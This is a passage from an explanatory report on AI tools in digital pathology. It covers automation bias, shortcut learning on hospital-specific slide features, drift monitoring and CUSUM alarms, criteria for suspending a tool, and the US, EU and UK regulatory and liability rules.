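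Experiments in mammography, where researchers chose which AI suggestions would be wrong, avoid some of this uncertainty. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another experiment, in which sensitivity fell by 32 points when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer, and eye tracking showed fewer fixations.

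One safeguard is for the pathologist to form an opinion first. According to Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, the tool is authorised for use this way, and shows its suspicious spot only after the pathologist's initial review. If the tool misses a cancer, the pathologist still has that first reading to rely on. This should help, but the pathologists in the Swiss study changed most of their estimates even though they had also given their own answer first. Reading first offers no protection if a laboratory lets the tool decide which slides a pathologist reads.

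### Why shortcut errors are hard to notice

A pathologist may catch some shortcut errors more easily than the errors in the throat study, because the tissue can look plainly malignant, as in BIFOLD's example. It is harder to notice that the errors share a cause. Suppose a hospital network has 2,000 cancer cases a year, 200 of them from hospital B, and its tool misses 15% of cancers from B and 5% of the others (invented figures). The tool misses 120 cancers, compared with 100 if B were like the rest, so overall sensitivity is 94% instead of 95%. A pathologist who sees 100 cancers a year from all the hospitals would encounter about six misses instead of five.

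The tool's confidence can also hide the problem. If the tissue fits cancer and benign disease equally well, the probability of cancer should be 50%. With the head start from the example of hospitals A and B, the classifier instead gives 90% if the slide is from A and 10% if it is from B, so its apparent confidence comes entirely from the hospital.

In the throat study, the model's six missed carcinomas all had low confidence scores, which the less experienced pathologists ignored. Training pathologists to pay attention to low scores could prevent some errors, but an error caused by a shortcut may not have a low score.

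### Tracking scores and embeddings

Software can monitor for changes without using any diagnoses. The simplest method is to track the share of slides the tool flags each week. Another method is to compare new embeddings with a stored reference set. Either should be done separately for each hospital and scanner, since the pooled figures in the example barely changed. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) proposes a separate monitor for each site and tests the idea in a simulation with breast images.

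A change in the embeddings, called drift, doesn't always mean that accuracy has fallen. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, took as their reference the three Dutch Camelyon hospitals that share a scanner, and tested a model on the other two:

| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, as a multiple of normal variation (Mahalanobis distance) | about 130 | about 270 |
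| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The hospital with the larger drift signal had no loss of accuracy. Guan and Zhou therefore also tracked a confidence index, which needs no diagnoses either:

$$\text{index}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-0.5|$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of tumour for image $i$. It fell where accuracy fell. But this was one model at two new hospitals, and the 20 batches from each hospital don't make the comparison much stronger.

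The index can also move the wrong way when a model relies on a shortcut. An ambiguous slide correctly scored 0.5 adds nothing to the index. If the hospital signature pushes that score to 0.1 or 0.9, the slide adds 0.8, so the index rises as the model gets worse. A shortcut that was active from the first day causes no drift, because the reference data already include it.

Monitoring can take months to detect even a clear change in a model's inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that the health insurer Clalit Health Services used to predict hospital admissions. In March 2023 a new laboratory kit changed the measured values of a blood enzyme, and Clalit's monitoring detected the change in mid-2023. The enzyme had little weight in the model, so the effect was small. Someone in the laboratory presumably knew about the new kit in March, so a rule that such changes trigger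 a retest could have avoided the delay.

### Reference slides and retesting

A laboratory can keep a fixed set of glass slides, rescan them every month and run the tool on the new images. The tissue hasn't changed, so a different result suggests that the scanner or the software has. Suppose the tool's flag normally changes on 1% of slides because their scores lie close to the threshold. With 100 slides, four or more changes would happen by chance less than once in 50 rescans.

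Rescanning old slides doesn't test today's staining, because the dyes are already on the glass (and slowly fade). To do that, the laboratory has to cut and stain fresh sections from stored tissue blocks. These won't contain exactly the same cells, so a few results will differ even if the staining hasn't changed.

Planned changes call for a retest before the tool goes back into use:

- **New scanner:** scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the flags.
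- **New dye or staining protocol:** stain neighbouring sections both ways, then test the tool on local cases with known diagnoses.
- **New model version:** run both versions on the same images and review every case where they disagree. If the foundation model has changed, the stored embeddings are no longer a valid reference for drift either.

### Counting missed cancers

Once diagnoses are available, the hospital can track sensitivity directly with a running score, which needs very little data. Each cancer the tool misses adds 10 points, each one it finds subtracts 1, and the score never drops below zero. An alarm goes off when the score reaches 40. If the tool misses 5% of cancers, a false alarm occurs about once every 2,100 cancers. If it misses 15%, the alarm goes off after 54 cancers on average, or 14 weeks at hospital B.

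Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tested one on mammography data by simulating a rise in the number of patients from groups on which the model did badly. The chart detected the fall in sensitivity quickly and with few false alarms.

However, automation bias weakens the monitoring as well as the diagnosis, because the chart counts only misses that somebody discovers. If pathologists overlook 40% of the cancers the tool misses, as they did in the throat study, those cancers go into the records as benign. A true miss rate of 15% then looks like just under 10%, and the average delay at hospital B grows from 14 weeks to about 45.

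Hospital B would have about 12 such hidden cancers a year. The network can look for them by rereading random negative cases, as in the silent trial, provided the second pathologist sees neither the first report nor the tool's result. If the whole network has about 8,000 negative cases, a random sample of 400 has a 54% chance of including none of B's 12. If all 400 rereads were instead drawn from hospital B's roughly 800 negative cases, they would include about six. A drift signal doesn't prove harm, but it is useful for deciding which hospital's cases to reread.

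In the Dutch CONFIDENT-P trial, pathologists in the AI group ordered immunohistochemistry, an antibody stain that helps reveal cancer, for every slide they judged negative (*Prospective Clinical Implementation of Paige Prostate Detect Artificial Intelligence Assistance*). This is more thorough than checking a sample and doesn't depend on the tool, but it costs far more.

Without such checks, missed cancers may go undiscovered for years. Urology Times (2025) reports on 213 Swedish men whose first prostate biopsies looked benign. Doctors found significant cancer in 88 of them within 30 months. The researchers selected these men, so this isn't a rate of missed cancers, and in some cases the needle may not have hit the tumour. But a hospital that waited for such diagnoses could use a faulty tool for more than two years before it had proof.

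Even a complete audit of cancer diagnoses wouldn't reveal that a biomarker model detects MSI instead of a *BRAF* mutation. To discover this, the hospital needs molecular results, including some from patients the model classified as negative.

### When to suspend a tool

Guan and Zhou don't say how far their confidence index should fall before a hospital switches a tool off, but a hospital can work out its own limit by comparing the tool with current practice. In the earlier example, model A would miss $60+300p$ cancers a year, where $p$ is now the chance that it is working as badly as at its worst site. The pathologists it would replace at first reading missed 120, so suspending it is better when $p$ is above 20%, even if a fault is still less likely than not. The limit would be higher if the tool's failures did less damage or if switching it off caused long delays.

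It helps to agree on the responses beforehand, when nobody is under pressure to keep the worklist moving. They might look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| Scanner, stain or model version changed without a retest | switch the tool off for the affected slides until it passes |
| Embeddings drift, but reference slides give the usual results | keep the tool running and reread 400 recent negatives from that hospital |
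| Flags change on four or more of 100 reference slides | suspend the tool on that scanner |
| Running score reaches 40 | suspend the tool at that hospital |

Suspending the tool protects only future patients. By the time the running score reaches 40 at hospital B, the tool will have missed about eight cancers, so the hospital also has to reread negative cases going back to the last satisfactory check.

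Pathologists also have to be able to work without the tool, and long use may erode that ability. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* describes a Polish study of 19 doctors experienced in colonoscopy. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unaided procedures afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, and colonoscopy isn't pathology. Still, a laboratory could guard against the same loss by having its pathologists read some cases without AI every week.

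## Who is responsible for the choice?

When a hospital suspends a faulty tool and rereads its old negative cases, it may find a patient whose cancer the tool missed. Four parties contributed to the missed diagnosis: the developer of the foundation model, the manufacturer of the diagnostic product, the hospital's laboratory director and the pathologist who signed the report. Each knew and controlled different things.

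| Party | What it can know | What it controls | What the law mainly requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | the pretraining slides and the robustness of the embeddings | the weights, versions and licence | little directly, unless it also makes the diagnostic product |
| Manufacturer | training slides by hospital and diagnosis, and results at each test site | the choice of foundation model, the downstream model, the threshold and the label | evidence that the product works for its stated use |
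| Laboratory director | local scanners, dyes, patients and test results | whether to buy, retest or suspend the tool | a check of the tool's performance before use |
| Reporting pathologist | the slide and the patient's history | the diagnosis | ordinary professional care, with the tool as an aid |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Paige developed both Virchow2 and the product Paige Prostate. A hospital laboratory that trains its own downstream model does most of the work a manufacturer would do.

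The manufacturer is best placed to discover that a tool relies on the hospital signature, because it knows which hospitals supplied which diagnoses. The laboratory director is better placed to discover that the tool fails on local slides. The pathologist makes the final diagnosis for each patient but is poorly placed to notice a pattern across cases.

### What the FDA authorises

In the United States, the FDA authorises a finished product for a stated use. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets out the requirements for software that points pathologists to suspicious areas. The label must list the specimen type, the intended users and the necessary equipment, such as the scanner, and describe situations in which the product may fail. The regulation doesn't mention foundation models, but the manufacturer must describe "any datasets used to train, tune,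 or test the software algorithm", which arguably includes the pretraining slides.

These requirements go back to Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorised in September 2021, according to Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab*. The label covers only slides scanned on the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and viewed in Paige's own software. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, Paige trained the tool on 33,543 slide images from a single American site, all from a Leica Aperio scanner. Yet a hospital that used the tool with that Leica scanner would be outside the label.

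The main accuracy study included slides from the internal site and 217 other sites around the world. It counted a cancer as found only if the tool also located it correctly.

| Source of slides | Cancers found | Benign slides left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Internal site | 128 of 136 (94.1%) | 177 of 183 (96.7%) |
| 217 outside sites | 166 of 175 (94.9%) | 215 of 234 (91.9%) |

Sensitivity held up well on outside slides, but false alarms were about two and a half times as common. According to the summary, blur, pen marks and other artefacts caused the false alarms, and differences in patients and slide preparation may explain the gap between the two groups.

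This is good evidence that the tool copes with many laboratories' staining. But it can't show whether the tool does badly at a particular hospital, because the outside sites supplied fewer than two slides each on average. Failing on every cancer from five of these sites would have caused only about four misses. A single Philips machine also scanned all the slides, so the study didn't test the tool on other scanners.

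A smaller study tested the effect of the scanner by scanning 35 cancer slides and 36 benign ones on three scanners at different locations within the internal site. The tool flagged every cancer on all three scanners. It also raised seven false alarms across six of the benign slides. None of those six can have been flagged on all three scanners, so the tool's answer differed between scanners for six of the 36 benign slides (17%). But rescanning the slides on one machine also changed the answer for three or four of them, so part of the variation isn't due to differences between scanners.

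The FDA also noted that the clinical study had not evaluated the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually rest on several biopsies.

A later product can reach the market through comparison with an earlier one. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared Ibex's Galen Second Read, which rechecks prostate biopsies that a pathologist has called benign, as "substantially equivalent" to Paige Prostate. Like Paige Prostate, it is cleared only for the Philips scanner. In one study, 12 pathologists at four sites found 90.5% of cancers without the tool and 93.9% with it, but their specificity fell from 91.1% to 87.9%. The published results are broken down by pathologist but not by site, although three pathologists worked at each site and Ibex could have calculated the site results.

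### New scanners and new versions

The FDA authorised one fixed version of Paige Prostate, which doesn't keep learning from hospitals' cases. A manufacturer that changes its product may need a new FDA review. Even if no new review is needed, the FDA's letter to Ibex says the manufacturer itself must review, approve and document the change.

Some manufacturers now agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the changes they may make and how they will test them. ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of metastasis and of dying from prostate cancer, has such a plan. According to the FDA's summary, Artera may add scanners that have their own FDA clearance once it has assessed them as the plan requires. Proscia (2026) has a similar plan for its viewing platform, covering scanners, image formats and displays.

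A new scanner is a bigger risk for Artera's product, where an algorithm reads the image, than for Proscia's, where a pathologist reads it. Artera can add scanners without another FDA submission, so a hospital should ask for the test results, which may not appear in a public summary. Neither company's plan, as described, covers a new foundation model.

More products of this type are arriving. In May 2026, HealthDay's *FDA Clears ArteraAI Breast for Breast Cancer Risk Stratification* reported that the FDA had cleared a breast cancer test that combines images with clinical data.

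### Tools that a laboratory builds itself

Hospitals have long built some of their own tests, and the FDA has mostly left these laboratory-developed tests alone. In May 2024 it issued a rule to regulate them as medical devices, in stages over four years. The FDA estimated that the rule would affect about 79,000 existing tests from 1,181 laboratories. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down.

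The dispute was about whether a test counts as a "device". According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA argued that a test's reagents and instruments together form a device, whoever assembles them. The laboratories argued that a test is a professional service. The court agreed with the laboratories and compared a test to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which depends on a device but isn't one. The government didn't appeal, and the FDA removed the rule's wording from its regulations on 19 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

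It is less clear what the ruling means for a pathology model. The court described laboratory-developed tests as services that professionals develop, validate and perform "within a single clinical laboratory". A hospital that trains a linear probe on another company's foundation model has done only part of the development. Papagiannopoulos points out that the court didn't explain what happens when more than one organisation develops a test.

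She also notes that laboratories and software companies could use the court's reasoning about tangible devices to challenge the FDA's authority over AI. A strong counterargument is that when Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, it kept software that analyses medical images under the FDA's authority. A hospital that builds its own model should therefore get legal advice before assuming that the ruling covers it, especially if it plans to share the model with other hospitals.

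Without FDA review, the main federal safeguard is CLIA. Its rules cover staff qualifications, quality control, inspections and regular proficiency tests, but not clinical validity, which is how well a test identifies or predicts the patient's condition. Shortcut learning can undermine clinical validity. A model meant to detect a *BRAF* mutation may detect MSI instead, yet still give consistent results in a well-run laboratory with qualified staff.

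### What the laboratory director has to check

Under CLIA, a laboratory that uses an FDA-authorised test unchanged has to show that it can get results "comparable to those established by the manufacturer" for accuracy and precision. If it modifies the test or builds its own, it has to establish the performance itself, including the effect of "interfering substances". Using Paige Prostate with a Leica scanner, which departs from the label, would probably count as a modification. The laboratory director can delegate the work but remains responsible for it.

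A director can carry out the full validation that the College of American Pathologists expects and still miss a fault. If the laboratory requires the tool to find at least 36 of 40 local cancers, a tool with a true local sensitivity of only 82% will pass about 13% of the time. The director should therefore record the number of cases, the reason for choosing that number, and the result.

### European and British rules

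In the European Union, software that helps to diagnose cancer from tissue falls under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation of 2017, normally in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. But some class C products that were already on sale in May 2022 can be sold until the end of 2028 under the previous rules, which let manufacturers certify most such products themselves. Buyers therefore have reason to ask which rules a product meets.

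A hospital can make a tool for its own patients without a notified body if it meets the conditions in Article 5(5). It must have a suitable quality management system, publish a declaration about the tool and review its clinical experience with the tool. From 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. It can't transfer the tool to another legal entity, so two separately owned hospitals can't simply share a model one of them built.

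The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI diagnostics that a notified body must assess. On a plain reading, a hospital's in-house tool falls outside this category. Manufacturers must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and security, and examine their data for biases that could affect people's health. They also need a written agreement that any supplier of an AI component, such as a foundation model, will give them the information they need to comply, though many components under open-source licences are exempt. Hospitals, as deployers, must follow the instructions for use, assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor it and, as far as they control the input data, make sure the data suit the tool's purpose.

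None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply to diagnostics in August 2027, but the Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Diagnostics get the later date, which applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed leaving most of these requirements to the laws on medical devices, so the rules could change again before 2028.

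A new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Suppliers of defective components can also be liable, and these could include a company that licenses a foundation model to the manufacturer. Someone who gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity isn't liable, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is.

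The United Kingdom has two sets of rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU's diagnostics regulation. Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from the older EU directive, but since June 2025 manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale. British law makes producers liable for defective goods, but it isn't settled whether software supplied on its own counts as goods.

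### Does any rule test for the hospital signature?

None of these rules explicitly requires a test for reliance on the hospital signature. The table shows the closest wording in each.

| Rule | Closest words | How a model could comply and still use the signature |
|---|---|---|
| US device regulation | "stratified by relevant confounders" | the manufacturer stratifies by scanner or age, but not by hospital |
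| CLIA | "interfering substances" | the laboratory tests only slides from its own hospital |
| EU diagnostics regulation | "repeatability, reliability and performance" | the test hospitals have the same mix of cases as the training hospitals |
| EU AI Act | "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness" | the manufacturer tests image noise and blur, but not a change of hospital |

The American wording, in the eCFR, comes closest. Its examples of confounders include patient demographics, medical history and scanning equipment. It doesn't list hospitals, but the FDA could treat them as relevant. In the example of hospitals A and B, the shortcut would be obvious from the sensitivity at each hospital but not from the accuracy.

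The same regulation also calls for a study of variation "between-scanner and between-site", which a manufacturer can do by scanning the same slides at several sites. In the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate, which comes under a closely related regulation, three American laboratories scanned slides from 52 samples on the same model of scanner. The summary doesn't mention that they cut or stained any tissue themselves. A study like that tests the scanning step but leaves out most of the hospital signature, which is what makes one hospital's slides look different from another's.

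The regulation also calls for training data that represent the conditions of use, and gives "multiple sites" as an example. But training on slides from several sites can also create the shortcut. Paige trained Paige Prostate on slides from one site, so that training set contained no differences between hospitals for the tool to learn. A better rule would require manufacturers to publish slide counts by hospital and diagnosis, along with results for each site, which buyers should ask for anyway.

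Xian and colleagues criticise the AI Act more generally, arguing that it recognises robustness but has too little detail to guide tests in a specific field. General wording can be defended, because a law that prescribed today's robustness index would soon be out of date, and the index doesn't predict errors on patients well enough to serve as a legal limit. Regulators could put the detail in guidance and update it.

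### When the hospital followed the label

Suppose a hospital buys an authorised prostate tool and uses it with the scanner named on its label. The tool passes the hospital's own test by detecting 36 of 40 cancers. A year later, the hospital discovers that the tool has been missing 18% of cancers in biopsies from one of its smaller laboratories, which uses a different dye.

The manufacturer can argue that it proved the tool's performance for the stated use, that the label warned of limitations and that only the hospital knew about the dye. It can add that a pathologist was supposed to read every slide in full. The hospital can reply that it followed the instructions and had no access to the training data. It may also argue that a product for ordinary stained biopsies should work with ordinary variations in dye, or that the label should name the dyes the product needs as clearly as it names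 the scanner.

Both arguments have some merit, and the facts should decide between them. If the manufacturer had already seen the same failure at a test site and reported only a pooled average, most of the blame belongs to the manufacturer. If the smaller laboratory changed its dye after the local test and nobody repeated the test, the blame belongs mainly to the hospital. If the manufacturer disclosed its results by site and the hospital tested slides from both laboratories, both may have missed the fault by chance. A patient who had to prove negligence might then get nothing, but the new EU directive could still provide compensation if the product was defective. Under that directive, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the hospital also made a mistake.

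FDA clearance doesn't automatically protect an American manufacturer from a lawsuit. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device cleared as equivalent to an older one, partly because the clearance process hadn't examined the safety of the design in its own right. The FDA also told Ibex in a letter that it doesn't evaluate information about contract liability warranties. So a hospital has to negotiate who pays if the tool fails, who must report faults and how quickly it can cancel the contract.

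It seems unfair to put most of the blame on the pathologist, although the "adjunct" statement on American labels makes that easy. In the Galen study, pathologists called a cancer benign in 113 readings and corrected 41 of them on a second look with the tool. The other 72 readings stayed benign, either because the tool didn't flag the cancer or because the pathologist rejected the flag. A pathologist who ignores a clear warning or skips part of a slide is responsible for that. But she can't be expected to detect a flaw in the training data from the cases on her screen, and a hospital that raises her workload because it bought the tool shares responsibility for what she misses.

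### What a research-only licence changes

Licence terms apply separately from medical regulation. The court ruling on laboratory-developed tests may free a hospital from FDA review, but Virchow2's licence still prohibits clinical use. The developer could sue for breach of the licence even if the tool worked perfectly.

The CC BY-NC-ND licence that covers UNI2-h and H-optimus-1 is less clear. It allows only uses that are not primarily intended for "commercial advantage or monetary compensation". A charitable hospital might argue that routine care qualifies, but the hospital charges for tests and competes for patients, so it would be safer to get written permission. The licence also bans sharing modified versions, so a hospital that fine-tuned UNI2-h to make it more robust couldn't pass the modified weights on to others.

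Products can carry a similar restriction. PathAI (2026) announced that its skin pathology tool, PathAssist Derm, had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. In a footnote, the company says the tool is for research use only and "Not for use in diagnostic procedures". A hospital that used such a product for diagnosis would take on much of the manufacturer's responsibility without having the manufacturer's data.

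Such restrictions protect patients from untested uses and developers from liability, but they may also prevent a hospital from using the most robust model with public weights for care. GigaPath-Flash has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, which allows clinical use but supplies the model "as is", without any warranty, so the hospital takes on responsibility for that use. If a commercial agreement is available, it may be worth paying for one that also includes information about the pretraining data and notice of new versions.

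### Telling patients and publishing results by site

The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when certain high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, help make decisions about them. This duty does not cover AI in diagnostic products, so whether to tell patients depends mostly on national law and the hospital's policy.

One argument against telling patients that AI is used is that they don't hear about the stain or the microscope either, and a notice could worry them without giving them a useful choice. This is fairly convincing when a pathologist reads every slide in full and the tool is only a second check. It is weaker when the tool replaces a test or is used to decide who waits longer, because its errors affect patients more directly.

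Some patients also have a specific reason to ask. In the FDA's summary for ArteraAI Prostate, cancer spread within ten years in an estimated 9.0% of African American men whom the tool had rated low-risk, compared with 2.9% of other men with the same rating. The study included only 72 African American patients, so the difference is uncertain, and the FDA asks users to take that into account. A man using a low-risk rating to choose between surgery and monitoring might reasonably want to know about this difference.

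At a minimum, the hospital should put the tool's name and version in the pathology report. If it later finds a fault in the tool, it can identify the patients whose slides need another look and tell them.

Publishing results by site would help other hospitals more than a notice to patients would. If manufacturers worry that a poor result could embarrass a test hospital, they can leave out its name and give its scanner, staining procedure and mix of cases, which are what a buyer needs. If they worry that a poor result could reflect chance, they can print the counts and confidence intervals. This would require more slides per site than Paige had, with one or two from each of 217 outside sites. With 100 cancers from each of ten sites, a site where the tool found 95 would have an interval of 89 to 98%, and a buyer could look for the site most like its own.
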